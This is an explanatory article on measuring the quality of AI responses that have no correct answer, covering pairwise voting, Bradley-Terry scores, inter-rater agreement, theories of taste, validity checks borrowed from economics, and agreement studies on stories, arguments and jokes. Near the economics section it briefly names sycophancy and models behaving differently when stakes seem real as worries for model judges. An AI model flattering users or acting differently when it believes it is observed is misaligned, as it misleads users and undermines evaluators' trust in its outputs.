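# Measuring the Quality of AI Responses When There Is No Correct Answer

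## Evaluating a response that has no correct answer

Evaluating a language model involves giving it prompts and measuring how good its responses are. This is easy for some prompts, because a sum has one correct answer and a program can be run against tests. Much of what people ask chatbots for has no correct answer to check against, but users still care whether an explanation is clear or a paragraph reads well. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can strongly prefer chat models tuned on human feedback even when those models score almost the same as others on tests with known answers.

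In an invented example, a patient with a cold asks a chatbot why antibiotics will not cure it. Response A is one short paragraph explaining that a virus causes the cold and that antibiotics damage parts that bacteria have and viruses lack. It compares taking an antibiotic for a cold to slashing the tyres of a burglar who came on foot. Response B is four times as long, with bullets under headings ("What causes a cold", "How antibiotics work", "When to see a doctor"). It also includes a note on antibiotic resistance and a list of symptoms that need a doctor's attention. Both responses are accurate.

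Now suppose that four hypothetical evaluators each choose the better response. The first shows both responses to a hundred users of the chatbot, and 60 vote for B, which looks more thorough. A doctor also picks B, but for its list of symptoms. A writing teacher picks A because its paragraph develops a single thought to the end, while B reads like a leaflet. The last evaluator gives A to one group of patients and B to another, then quizzes both groups the next day. The patients who read A explain better why the drug would not have worked, because they remember the burglar. If the quiz had asked when a cold needs a doctor, the patients who read B would have done better, because A never mentions it. It is hard to say that any of the four evaluators made a mistake.

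### Which quality, and is there a fact about it?

Part of the disagreement arises because the evaluations cover different qualities. The writing teacher judges an aesthetic quality, whether the prose is good to read. The quiz tests an explanatory quality, whether the reader understands something after reading. Length, headings and tone are stylistic qualities, which anyone can describe without deciding whether they improve the response. A response can be dull and still explain its subject very well, or mislead the reader with a lovely analogy.

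Researchers often score several qualities of a response separately. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses four axes: factual quality, correct language, clarity, and helpfulness in the user's own situation. Factual quality accounts for most of the result on questions that ask for stable information, but all four axes matter on questions that call for advice. For example, a medically accurate answer can still ignore that the patient is frightened or cannot afford the treatment. A single vote between two responses doesn't show which of these qualities the voter preferred. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reproduces a case from a public collection of votes in which the user typed "Whats 1 + 1.. 11 right?" and preferred the second of two responses. The vote is recorded only as "B", so nobody can tell from it whether the user found that response more accurate or just friendlier.

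Sometimes the answer key is missing because nobody has done the work to find the answer. For example, a quiz would establish how many patients can say, a day after reading A, why an antibiotic would not help them. Other questions, such as whether the burglar is a charming image or a silly one, may have no factual answer, or at least not the same one for every reader.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put this difference into a statistical model. They start from

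$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \epsilon_{ijt}$$

where $Y_{ijt}$ is the label that rater $i$ gives to item $j$ on occasion $t$, $\mu_j$ is the item's true label and $\epsilon_{ijt}$ is error. The error has three sources: the difficulty of the item, the rater's lasting habits or lack of expertise, and passing circumstances such as tiredness. All this presupposes that each item has one true label. For tasks where that is doubtful, Chew and colleagues let the true label differ from rater to rater, and then two people who disagree can both be right. The choice has practical consequences. If there is a shared truth and the raters err independently, an average over many of them comes closer to it. An average over people with different tastes may describe nobody's taste in particular.

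More information settles only some disagreements. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls an input ambiguous when a judge lacks something needed to interpret it, and polyphonic when several views of it are valid. If an evaluator does not know whether the patient is a nurse or a ten-year-old, the input is ambiguous, and learning the patient's age and job would resolve much of the ambiguity. But readers who know that the patient is a forty-year-old schoolteacher may still disagree about the burglar, and no further detail about her will resolve that disagreement.

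### Constructs, correlates and targets

Social scientists call the quality they want to measure a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines it as a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. Clarity and good prose are both constructs. A correlate, or proxy, is something observable that tends to go with the construct, as short sentences tend to go with clarity. A proxy can also reflect things it wasn't meant to measure. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of measuring "employee quality" by past salary, which builds existing gender and racial pay gaps into the score.

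The target is the measurement that an evaluator decides to treat as the truth. The same measurement can be a target for one evaluator and only a correlate for another. A company that wants to know which reply its customers will choose can use the 60 votes for B as its target. A hospital that wants its patients to understand their treatment can use those votes as a correlate at best.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, describe four levels that lead from a vague idea to a number. In the antibiotics case, the first level might be everything that anyone could mean by a "clear" explanation. The second would be an explicit definition, such as that a patient without medical training can afterwards state why the drug fails. The third would be the instrument, a quiz of five questions with a marking scheme, and the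 fourth would be the scores. Wallach and colleagues want to keep the definition separate from the instrument partly so that people outside machine learning can debate the definition. A patient, for example, may have a lot to say about what "clear" should mean but nothing about marking schemes. Whether the quiz captures clarity is a question of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure.

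For open-ended responses the candidate targets are these:

- User preference is the choice that people who use the system make between responses, usually by voting.
- An expert rating is the judgement of someone with training in the subject or in writing, such as the doctor or the writing teacher.
- A judge panel combines the verdicts of several judges, human or model, by majority or by average.
- The effect on the reader is what people know or do after reading, for instance their score on a quiz.
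- A computed text feature is a number that a program extracts from the text, such as average sentence length or the count of headings.
- A model judge is a language model that an evaluator prompts to score responses or to pick the better one.

Each entry needs more detail. "User preference" should specify which users, and "expert" should specify which field, as the doctor and the teacher show. Wallach and colleagues raise the same issue for human raters in general, noting that specialists and members of an affected group notice different things, while crowdworkers cost less and may need more training.

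### Rating and comparing

Most of these judges can either rate one response, with a score such as 4 out of 5, or make a pairwise comparison, deciding only which of two responses is better.

Ratings depend on how each rater uses the scale. A strict rater might give response A a 3 and response B a 2, while a lenient rater might give A a 5 and B a 4. Both prefer A, but if the strict rater sees only A and the lenient rater sees only B, B wins by 4 to 3. The scale also matters for model judges. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tried scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 and found the closest match with human scores on 0–5.

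Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, asks visitors to compare answers because comparison avoids the problem of strict and lenient raters. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they could not expect a large crowd of strangers to apply one grading rubric consistently, so they ask only which of two answers is better. A visitor types any prompt and sees responses from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor then presses one of four buttons (A is better, B is better, tie, both are bad) and learns the models' names only after voting (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). By January 2024, the site had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users.

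A comparison shows which reply is better, but not how good either one is. If both replies told the patient to finish some leftover antibiotics, one of them could still win, so the "both are bad" button lets raters reject both. Forcing a choice also loses information when a rater is torn. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes forced choice, where the rater must pick a single option, from a format in which the rater ticks every option that seems reasonable. A rater might think response B is helpful for a worried parent but not for someone reading on a phone in a queue. If that rater is forced to choose and picks "yes", the answer looks the same as a firm "yes".

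### From comparisons to scores

A pile of votes is not yet a ranking, since some models meet stronger opponents than others. The usual remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model $m$ a score $\xi_m$ and assumes that the probability of $m$ beating $m'$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\xi_{m'} - \xi_m}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Suppose model X wins 60 of 100 votes against Y. The gap between their scores is then the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. If Y also wins 60 of 100 against Z, the gaps add up to 0.81, and the formula predicts that X will beat Z about 69% of the time, even if no one has compared them. With many models, no set of scores matches every observed win rate exactly, so a computer searches for the scores that make the votes most probable. Only the gaps matter, so Chiang and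 colleagues fix one model's score at zero. They also give less weight to votes on pairs that the platform shows often, so that its choice of pairs doesn't bias the result.

The scores depend on the statistical model's assumptions. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), these include unbiased sampling of comparisons and a chain of comparisons connecting every AI model to every other. Without such a chain, the data can't determine the gap in scores between unconnected groups of models. The formula also can't represent a cycle, where X usually beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, which is quite possible when voters weigh several qualities at once.

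The basic version also treats every judge as equally discerning. Xu and colleagues, who work with model judges, multiply the gap by a number $\gamma_k$ for each judge $k$. At the gap of 0.81, a judge with $\gamma_k = 1$ picks X over Z 69% of the time, a judge with $\gamma_k = 2$ does so 84% of the time, and a judge with $\gamma_k$ near zero chooses almost at random. In their simulations, ignoring these differences produced biased scores whose error margins kept shrinking as votes were added, so more data made a wrong ranking look more certain. They caution that $\gamma_k$ measures how consistently a judge follows the ranking inferred from all the judges, so a judge with a high $\gamma_k$ is not necessarily right.

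A Bradley-Terry score therefore measures how likely a model is to win with these judges on these prompts. If writing teachers had cast the hundred votes on the antibiotics responses, the model that wrote A might well have scored higher.

### Agreement between raters

Before trusting raters, evaluators usually check how often they concur. The raw percentage misleads, because two people who guess will agree some of the time. Chance-corrected coefficients deal with this by comparing the observed agreement $A_o$ with the agreement $A_e$ that one would expect from chance:

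$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

For example, two raters judge the same 100 pairs of responses, labelled A and B in each pair. They agree on 70 pairs, and each picks A half the time. If they chose at random, both would pick A in a quarter of the pairs and B in another quarter, so the agreement expected by chance, $A_e$, is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.4, which means the raters achieved 40% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

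Kappa also depends on how often each rater uses each category. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives an example with the same 70 agreements, where one rater uses the first category 30 times and the other uses it 40 times. Expected agreement rises to 0.54, and kappa falls to about 0.35. The correction for chance becomes very large when most items belong to one category. If 95% do, two raters who assign labels at random in those proportions will agree on 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance.

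Kappa in this form treats every disagreement alike, which suits a choice between A and B but not a five-point scale. Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement, observed ($D_o$) and expected ($D_e$):

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Alpha lets the evaluator specify how serious each disagreement is. With squared distances, ratings of 4 and 5 count as a disagreement of 1, while ratings of 1 and 5 count as a disagreement of 16. Alpha also works with more than two raters and with missing ratings. On both coefficients, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

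Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, reports that computational linguists have settled on an agreement coefficient of 0.8 as the threshold for reliable labels, though they sometimes accept a little less. He also shows that a high overall coefficient can hide low agreement on part of the data. When four raters scored how coherent a dialogue character's responses were, alpha was 0.786 overall and 0.794 on the responses that addressed the user's question, but only 0.097 on the evasive ones, which made up about half the data. The raters could therefore tell the two kinds of response apart but hardly agreed on which evasive responses were more coherent.

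The 0.8 convention comes from tasks in which written guidelines are supposed to fix a correct label for every item, and it may not suit matters of taste. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) distinguishes disagreement between raters from reliability, which it defines as each rater's consistency, whatever their point of view. A doctor who always prefers the response with the warning signs and a teacher who always prefers the better paragraph would produce a low kappa, though each is perfectly consistent. Raters who share a prejudice, however, will agree with one another and can produce a high kappa.

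### What developers do with the measurements

Developers also use these measurements to build models. They consult rankings when deciding which version to release, and they train on preference data, often through a reward model, a second model trained to predict which response people would choose. Khurana and colleagues note that the most common methods of preference training optimise for the majority's choice. In the antibiotics example, training on the users' votes would push the model towards headings and bullets, even for the 40 people in a hundred who wanted the short paragraph. Training on the quiz about why the drug fails would push it towards responses like the one with the burglar. In either case, the developer may keep training after a higher score has stopped meaning a better response, which researchers call over-optimisation.

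## Measurement theory: validity when the true value is unknown

To notice over-optimisation, a developer needs a standard of "better" that doesn't depend on the score. For prose, this first requires explaining how a judgement of taste could be correct. One answer is to rely on unusually good judges, and another is to rely on agreement among people who know the field. A third is to measure the distribution of opinions instead of seeking a single correct verdict.

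### Hume's true judges

In *Of the Standard of Taste*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume tried to reconcile two common beliefs. The first is that beauty exists only in the mind of the person who feels it, so nobody's taste can be mistaken. The second is that a reader who ranks John Ogilby equal to Milton is badly mistaken. Hume argued that some features of a text naturally tend to please people, but few readers are in a good position to feel the effect, because they are prejudiced, for instance, or have read too little to compare the text with anything better. He therefore took as his standard the joint verdict of "true judges", who have good sense, delicate taste, practice, wide experience comparing works, and no prejudice.

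Hume described delicacy of taste as the ability to notice small ingredients in a mixture, and he illustrated it with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a barrel of wine and call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom. Hume also advised reading a work more than once, because "florid and superficial" beauty pleases at first and then loses its appeal. This is a problem for evaluators who collect votes a few seconds after the reader first sees a response.

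The standard objection to Hume's account is that it is circular, because it defines good writing as whatever good critics approve and good critics as the people who approve good writing. Windsor (2023) replies in *Not Circular* that Hume has a separate way to find good works, the test of time. Homer pleased readers in Athens and still pleases them in London, and we can know that without first choosing any critics. Critics can derive rules about what pleases from works that have lasted, then use those rules to find out who notices faults. In Windsor's example, two friends are looking at Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus* when one points out that a disciple's receding hand is much too large. The other had missed it and has to admit to having less delicate taste. Windsor concedes that the test of time can go wrong for centuries, since Caravaggio was out of favour from the mid-1600s until the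 early twentieth century.

A chatbot response written this morning hasn't yet faced the test of time, but an evaluator can still use the rules by planting a small fault in a good explanation and seeing which judges find it. Because the evaluator knows what the fault is, this would show whether a judge can perceive faults, but not whether the judge gives them the right weight against, say, a memorable analogy.

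Hume thought that no standard could settle some differences of taste. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and some people like concise writing while others like it rich. He called such preferences innocent. If the writing teacher prefers the short antibiotics response only because she likes brevity, Hume would not say that the 60 users who chose the long one were wrong.

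### Amabile's agreeing judges

The psychologist Teresa Amabile needed to measure creativity in experiments and could not wait for posterity. Her definition is that a product is creative to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree that it is. "Appropriate" observers are people familiar with the kind of work in question. Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller (2011), in *Consensual Assessment*, describe the method that follows from it, the consensual assessment technique:

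1. Several people carry out the same open-ended task, such as writing a poem.
2. Judges who know the field rate every poem against the other poems in the set, and not against the greatest poems ever written.
3. Each judge works alone and sees the poems in a different random order. The researcher gives the judges no training and no criteria.
4. If the task is new, the judges also rate technical quality and, where it makes sense, aesthetic appeal. The researcher can then check whether "creativity" is something other than polish.
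5. The researcher calculates how well the judges agree.

Evaluators of language models often train raters on a rubric, which is the opposite of the third step. Hennessey and colleagues object that this training makes agreement hard to interpret, since the raters may agree only because of it.

The main difficulty is deciding who counts as an appropriate judge. Cseh and Jeffries (2019), in *A Scattered CAT*, found that one study required eight years of professional experience and another three years of coursework. The choice of judges can change the result. Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, collected 205 very short science-fiction poems from students and had 10 published poets and 106 other students rate their creativity. They measured reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which estimates how consistent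 a panel's average rating is (and differs from Krippendorff's alpha). The poets scored 0.832 and the students 0.935, so the students look like the better panel if agreement is the only criterion. But the two panels' average ratings correlated at only 0.216, and we can't use Amabile's definition to choose between them without first deciding who is an appropriate judge.

Hennessey and colleagues would accept much of this. They hold that judgements of creativity are always relative to a time, a place and a field of people who know the work, and that there may be no ultimate criteria to find. Kaufman and colleagues add that Nobel and Pulitzer prizes work the same way, and that later generations may overrule the judges. This defence is reasonable for poetry, which has a recognisable field. It is weaker for a medical explanation, because the relevant knowledge is split between doctors, who know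 the medicine, and patients, who know what it is like not to understand it.

### The spread as the target

On the third view, there is no single correct verdict. If 60 of 100 users prefer response B, the thing to measure is the 60/40 split, and a measure that predicts "B" with certainty is wrong even though most users prefer B. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* (2024) attributes a similar view to Hume, in which the true judges' joint verdict is the standard because it includes their blameless differences, not because they agree.

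Some of the spread in raters' choices is noise rather than taste, because people misread, get tired and press the wrong button. Two very different groups can also produce the same split. In one, 60 people firmly prefer response B and 40 firmly prefer response A. In the other, all 100 are nearly indifferent, and each picks B with a probability of 0.6.

The evaluator can tell the two groups apart by asking everyone again a week later. In the first group, everyone repeats their vote. In the second, only about 52% do, because each person has a 0.36 chance of picking B twice and a 0.16 chance of picking A twice. Disagreement that persists when people are asked again reflects real differences between them, and the rest is error.

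A developer who sends everyone the same response must still choose one. The split doesn't determine which, but unlike the verdict "B is better", it shows how many people the choice will disappoint.

### Kinds of validity

None of these views supplies a true value to check a rating against. Psychologists have the same problem when they measure intelligence and anxiety, so they look for several kinds of indirect evidence. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl established the term "construct validity" for this in 1955. Samuel Messick later argued for treating the other kinds of validity as parts of construct validity. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) summarises his view as uniting content, criteria and consequences. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) draw on Messick and others to list seven aspects of validity,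 and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies that list to model judges. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree.

Suppose a model judge scores explanations for clarity from 1 to 10. The weakest evidence that the scores measure clarity is face validity, meaning that they look plausible. Face validity proves very little, although implausible scores are a reason to reject a measure.

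Content validity concerns whether the score covers all the relevant parts of clarity and nothing else. A score based only on sentence length would miss whether an explanation's steps are in the right order. The score must also combine the parts correctly. If the judge averages ratings for "easy words" and "logical order", an explanation with simple words and scrambled steps gets a middling score even though nobody can follow it. For a contested concept such as good prose, Jacobs and Wallach ask evaluators to at least state which understanding of it the score is meant to capture.

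To check criterion validity, researchers compare the score with something closer to the truth. For an explanation, this might be a quiz that tests whether readers understood it. For charm or elegance, it is hard to think of anything closer to the truth than somebody's judgement, so this check is mostly unavailable for style.

Predictive validity is related but broader. It is whether the score predicts other things that should go with clarity, such as how often readers need to ask a follow-up question. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of American hospitals that used predicted care costs to decide which patients needed extra help. Black and white patients with the same predicted costs differed in health, because costs also reflect access to care. When a prediction like this fails, Wallach and colleagues look for the fault in either the definition of the concept or the instrument.

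Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same quality. It is easy to test, but measures can agree because they share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach point out that a tool for predicting reoffending from arrest records will agree with other tools that use arrest records, even if arrests are a poor guide to crime. Hennessey and colleagues make the same criticism of creativity tests, many of which psychologists validated against one another.

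A measure lacks discriminant validity when its scores track something they shouldn't. Early measures of social intelligence had this problem because they correlated highly with measures of mental alertness. A clarity score would have the same problem if it correlated with response length more strongly than clarity itself does.

Theoretical validity requires scores to vary as a theory of the quality predicts, which is close to what Jacobs and Wallach call hypothesis validity. They also list consequential validity, which concerns the effects of using the measure. For example, a hospital might cut warnings from its leaflets to raise their clarity score.

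A score could pass all of these checks and still be wrong. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) argues that validation can't show that a measure recovers some fundamental truth, but that researchers can state their criteria openly and improve them. The same standard applies to human and machine raters, since both are fallible.

### How economists value what nobody sells

Economists have worked for decades on the similar problem of valuing things that have no market price, such as what a cleaner river is worth to the people who live nearby. In a stated-preference survey, they describe a policy and its cost and ask people how they would vote. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) argue that the checks economists developed for these surveys also suit language models when a question has no correct answer.

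They tried this with a published survey on water quality in the basins of the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee rivers. The survey grades water from Level 1 (natural) to Level 6 (extremely degraded) and proposes an annual household tax for five years. One policy would improve every area by one level. Another would bring every area up to at least Level 3. Another would bring every area up to at least Level 2, which includes everything the Level 3 policy delivers and more. Each policy could apply to the household's own watershed, to a watershed of the same size elsewhere, or to the whole region, which contains the home and is about 25 times larger than either watershed.

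Alexander and Kling asked six models from Anthropic and OpenAI to advise a family of four and to end with a yes or no vote. They made the model an adviser because a person who would pay less for a better policy may be confused, while an adviser who recommends paying less for it has made a mistake. They tried ten tax levels from $20 to $3,000 and household incomes of $35,000, $75,000 and $200,000. With nine scenarios and ten answers to each question, this came to 16,200 votes. They defined a model's willingness to pay as the lowest tax at which fewer than half its votes were yes. Before the second of two rounds, they recorded their predictions about income and the whole region.

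The simplest prediction is that support falls as the tax rises, and two models failed this test. With income set at $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 first-round answers, even when the tax was $3,000 a year. GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87% of the time at that tax. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o voted yes less often as the tax rose for the distant watershed, but they accepted almost any tax for the family's own. The two newest models behaved as economists would expect. At $3,000, Claude Sonnet 5 never voted yes and GPT-5.6 Terra did so 8% of the time.

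Some other tests hardly separated the models. The Level 2 policy should be worth at least as much as the Level 3 policy it contains, and Alexander and Kling found only one exception, which was within the noise. A distant watershed was worth less than the local one in all 33 comparisons they could score. Willingness to pay never fell as income rose in 69 comparisons. But these results make the weaker models look better than they are, because Alexander and Kling could not score a comparison if both values were above $3,000. A model that always answers yes can therefore rarely fail these tests.

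The size of the region was a harder test. The whole region contains the home watershed, so cleaning all of it should be worth at least as much as cleaning the home watershed alone. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every comparison that Alexander and Kling could score, while Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o together failed five of eight.

The models did less well on convergent validity. In an earlier round, Alexander and Kling had asked the four older models to name the highest tax worth paying, without suggesting an amount. Haiku's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650 for a family earning $100,000, yet when offered a price of $3,000 for a family earning less, it accepted every time. Letting Haiku reason before naming a figure multiplied its answers by 2.8. The newest models' answers were consistent with each other but differed from people's. At an income of $75,000, Sonnet 5's values averaged about four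 times those of the human respondents, and Terra's about six times. Their values also rose at least in proportion to income, whereas people's usually rise much more slowly.

Alexander and Kling conclude that a model which passes has given coherent answers, which need not be correct. A model could pass with a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income minus a discount for distance, without weighing the scenario. It could also have learned from economics papers what the tests expect. The study covers only one survey. Alexander and Kling also did not swap the order of "yes" and "no", so a bias towards one option might explain some of the cases where a model accepted every price.

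### From water quality to clarity

Alexander and Kling leave applications outside economics to later work, but their approach translates fairly directly to explanations and prose. In the table, an evaluator is testing a model judge that scores texts for a named reader.

| Check | In the economic survey | For a clarity or style score |
|---|---|---|
| Response to cost | Support falls as the tax rises | The score falls when the evaluator deletes a step the reader needs, and falls again with the next deletion |
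| Scope | A policy is worth at least as much as a smaller policy it contains | For a beginner, a text that defines its technical terms scores at least as high as the same text without the definitions |
| Distance | A faraway watershed is worth less | An explanation written for nurses scores lower when the reader is ten years old |
| Income | Willingness to pay rises with income | The penalty for jargon shrinks as the reader's expertise grows |
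| Convergence | Votes and open questions give similar values | Scores out of ten and pairwise choices put the texts in the same order |
| Criterion | Stated values match real payments | Readers of high-scoring explanations do better on a quiz |
| Reliability | The answer survives repetition | The same text gets about the same score tomorrow |
| Incentive compatibility | The question rewards honest answers | The score doesn't rise when the prompt says that the user wrote the text and is proud of it |
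| Consequentiality | Respondents believe the survey matters | The score stays the same when the prompt says that a hospital will print the winner |

Alexander and Kling did not test incentive compatibility or consequentiality, but they connect each to a known worry about language models. For incentive compatibility, the worry is sycophancy, a model's tendency to give users the answers they want. For consequentiality, it is that a model may behave differently when the stakes appear real.

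A judge that gives every text 9 out of 10 never ranks a damaged text above the original, just as a model that accepts every tax never violates the scope tests. So besides counting reversals, the evaluator should check that damaging a text lowers its score, as researchers do in sensitivity tests on model judges.

The translation works better for explanation than for style, because explanation has more theory to draw on. In the antibiotics example, a patient can't understand why the drug fails without knowing that viruses lack the parts antibiotics attack, so deleting the sentence that says this must make the explanation worse. Readers may disagree about whether deleting a heading improves the prose. For style, the safest predictions concern damage that nearly everyone would recognise, such as shuffled sentences or a point made three times. These flaws are close to Hume's key in the barrel.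 But a judge could detect all of them and still prefer the leaflet to the paragraph about the burglar.

### The ceiling that unreliable ratings impose

Evaluators often validate a new measure by correlating it with human ratings. Noise in the ratings limits how high this correlation can go, so even a perfect measure can look like a failure. This limit follows from the simplest version of the error model from Chew and colleagues, $X = T + E$, where a rater's score $X$ is the text's true score $T$ plus an error $E$ that is unrelated to $T$.

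The rater's reliability $\rho$ is the share of the variance in the scores that comes from true differences between texts:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

If two raters are equally noisy and their errors are independent, $\rho$ is also the correlation between their scores. Now take a perfect measure, which returns $T$ itself. Its covariance with $X$ is just $\sigma_T^2$, because the error is unrelated to $T$. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

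$$r_{\max} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T \, \sigma_X} = \frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_X} = \sqrt{\rho}$$

If a single rater's scores have a reliability of 0.3, a perfect measure would correlate with them at only about 0.55. An evaluator who rejects a measure because it correlates at 0.5 may be rejecting a nearly perfect one.

The remedy is to average several raters. With $k$ raters the true score stays the same, while the variance of the averaged error falls to $\sigma_E^2/k$. Putting this into the definition of reliability gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

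$$\rho_k = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2/k} = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

For nine raters with a reliability of 0.3 each, this is 2.7/3.4, or about 0.79. The ceiling is the square root of that, about 0.89. Three raters would give a ceiling of 0.75 and thirty would give 0.96, so most of the gain comes from the first nine raters.

A reliability of 0.3 is realistic for creative writing. Kaufman and colleagues' ten poets had an alpha of 0.832, which implies about 0.33 for a single poet. Their student panel had an alpha of 0.935, mainly because it was so large. When Kaufman and colleagues used the formula to estimate alpha for ten students, it fell to 0.575, which implies about 0.12 for a single student.

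If two measures are noisy, the highest correlation we can expect between them is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For the averages of the full panels of poets and students, that limit is about 0.88, far above the actual correlation of 0.216. Noise therefore explains very little of the disagreement. The two groups were responding to different things in the poems, and recruiting more of either would not have made their averages agree.

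The formula also doesn't account for errors that raters share. If every rater gives headings too much weight, that bias is part of $T$, and averaging doesn't reduce it. A correlation of 0.89 with nine such raters would show only that the new measure overweights headings as much as they do.

Finally, the calculation treats all disagreement as error, which is wrong under the third view of taste. Suppose that 30% of the variance in ratings comes from quality that everyone sees, 40% from each rater's lasting personal taste and 30% from passing noise. Two raters' scores still correlate at 0.3, but one rater's scores from two occasions correlate at 0.7. A measure of the shared quality can correlate with that rater's scores at no more than 0.55, while a measure fitted to her taste could reach the square root of 0.7, about 0.84. Averaging nine raters removes most of the personal taste along with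 the noise, which helps in measuring shared quality but removes the data needed to measure how much tastes differ.

Measuring a particular person's taste is difficult in practice. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) examined people's evaluations of AI responses in the PRISM dataset and found stable differences in how much weight they gave to various features. But each person had supplied only a few judgements. The estimates for individuals did not reproduce well, and on average personal information improved the predicted rankings only slightly.

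## Agreement studies: how far raters concur

Researchers have measured agreement between raters for stories, arguments, jokes, explanations and office work. Most of the figures fall well below the 0.8 that computational linguists ask for, and raters agree much more on some qualities of the same text than on others.

### Stories

In *Art or Artifice?* (2023), Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues adapted the Torrance test, a psychological test of creativity, to short fiction. Eight writers, teachers and students of writing proposed 126 ways to measure creativity in a story. The researchers condensed these into 14 yes/no questions, such as whether the ending feels earned. Ten other experts, including writing professors and literary agents, then applied the questions to 48 stories. Twelve came from *The New Yorker*, and three language models wrote the other 36 from one-sentence summaries of the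 same plots. Three experts read each story without knowing who wrote it.

Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, averaged 0.41 over the 14 questions. The experts agreed more about originality of theme (0.66) than about coherence (0.27), the reverse of what one might expect. Kappa was also 0.66 for whether the story has a second level of meaning. The experts said yes to that question for 89% of the *New Yorker* stories and at most 11% of any model's, and raters agree more easily when texts differ that much.

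The experts agreed better on how many of the 14 tests a story passed, with a correlation of 0.69. Chakrabarty and colleagues therefore recommend that one expert answer all the questions about a story. But the *New Yorker* stories passed about 12 tests on average and those by GPT-3.5 about one, so any two experts who could tell the two groups apart would produce a high correlation. The correlation would probably be lower for stories by two models of similar ability.

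### Arguments

In *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) defined 15 qualities of an argument, including its overall quality. Seven of the researchers first rated 20 online comments using short definitions, and Krippendorff's alpha was at most 0.22 for every quality. They discussed the results, rewrote the guidelines and chose three annotators to score 320 texts from a debate website on a scale from 1 to 3. On the 304 texts that all three considered to be arguments, alpha ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality. Each figure comes from the two annotators who agreed most on that quality, so it overstates the agreement among all three.

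Wachsmuth and colleagues also report that at least two of the three annotators gave the same clarity score on 90% of texts, even though clarity's alpha was only 0.35. A majority was likely by chance because there were only three possible scores and 2 was by far the most common. Three people choosing at random, in roughly the proportions the annotators used, would produce a majority about 88% of the time.

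Asking raters a simpler question doesn't necessarily raise agreement. *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (2020) cites a study in which crowdworkers only had to say what they would recommend to a friend preparing a speech, and kappa averaged 0.12. Agreement can also be very high. In *A School Student Essay Corpus for Analyzing Interactions of Argumentative Structure* (2024), two annotators scored the quality of 120 school essays with alphas between 0.77 and 0.95.

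### Jokes

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) collects published agreement figures for hundreds of criteria, including many for humour. In one dataset, 20 people rated each of 10,000 short texts, and alpha was 0.52 for offensiveness but only 0.12 for funniness. Three comedians who judged the originality of 240 jokes reached a kappa of 0.19. But three annotators largely agreed on the targets of dark jokes, and trained coders agreed on whether a television scene contained parody. People seem to agree fairly well on a joke's target or technique, but hardly at all on how funny or original it is.

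| Quality | Agreement | Raters | Items | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality of a story's theme | Fleiss' kappa 0.66 | 3 experts per story, from 10 | 48 stories | Chakrabarty and colleagues |
| Narrative ending | Fleiss' kappa 0.48 | as above | 48 stories | Chakrabarty and colleagues |
| Coherence of a story | Fleiss' kappa 0.27 | as above | 48 stories | Chakrabarty and colleagues |
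| Overall quality of an argument | alpha 0.51 | best pair of 3 | 304 texts | Wachsmuth and colleagues |
| Clarity of an argument | alpha 0.35 | best pair of 3 | 304 texts | Wachsmuth and colleagues |
| Emotional appeal | alpha 0.26 | best pair of 3 | 304 texts | Wachsmuth and colleagues |
| Target of a dark-humour meme | kappa 0.72 | 3 | 3,503 memes | Spangher and colleagues |
| Originality of a joke | kappa 0.19 | 3 comedians | 240 jokes | Spangher and colleagues |
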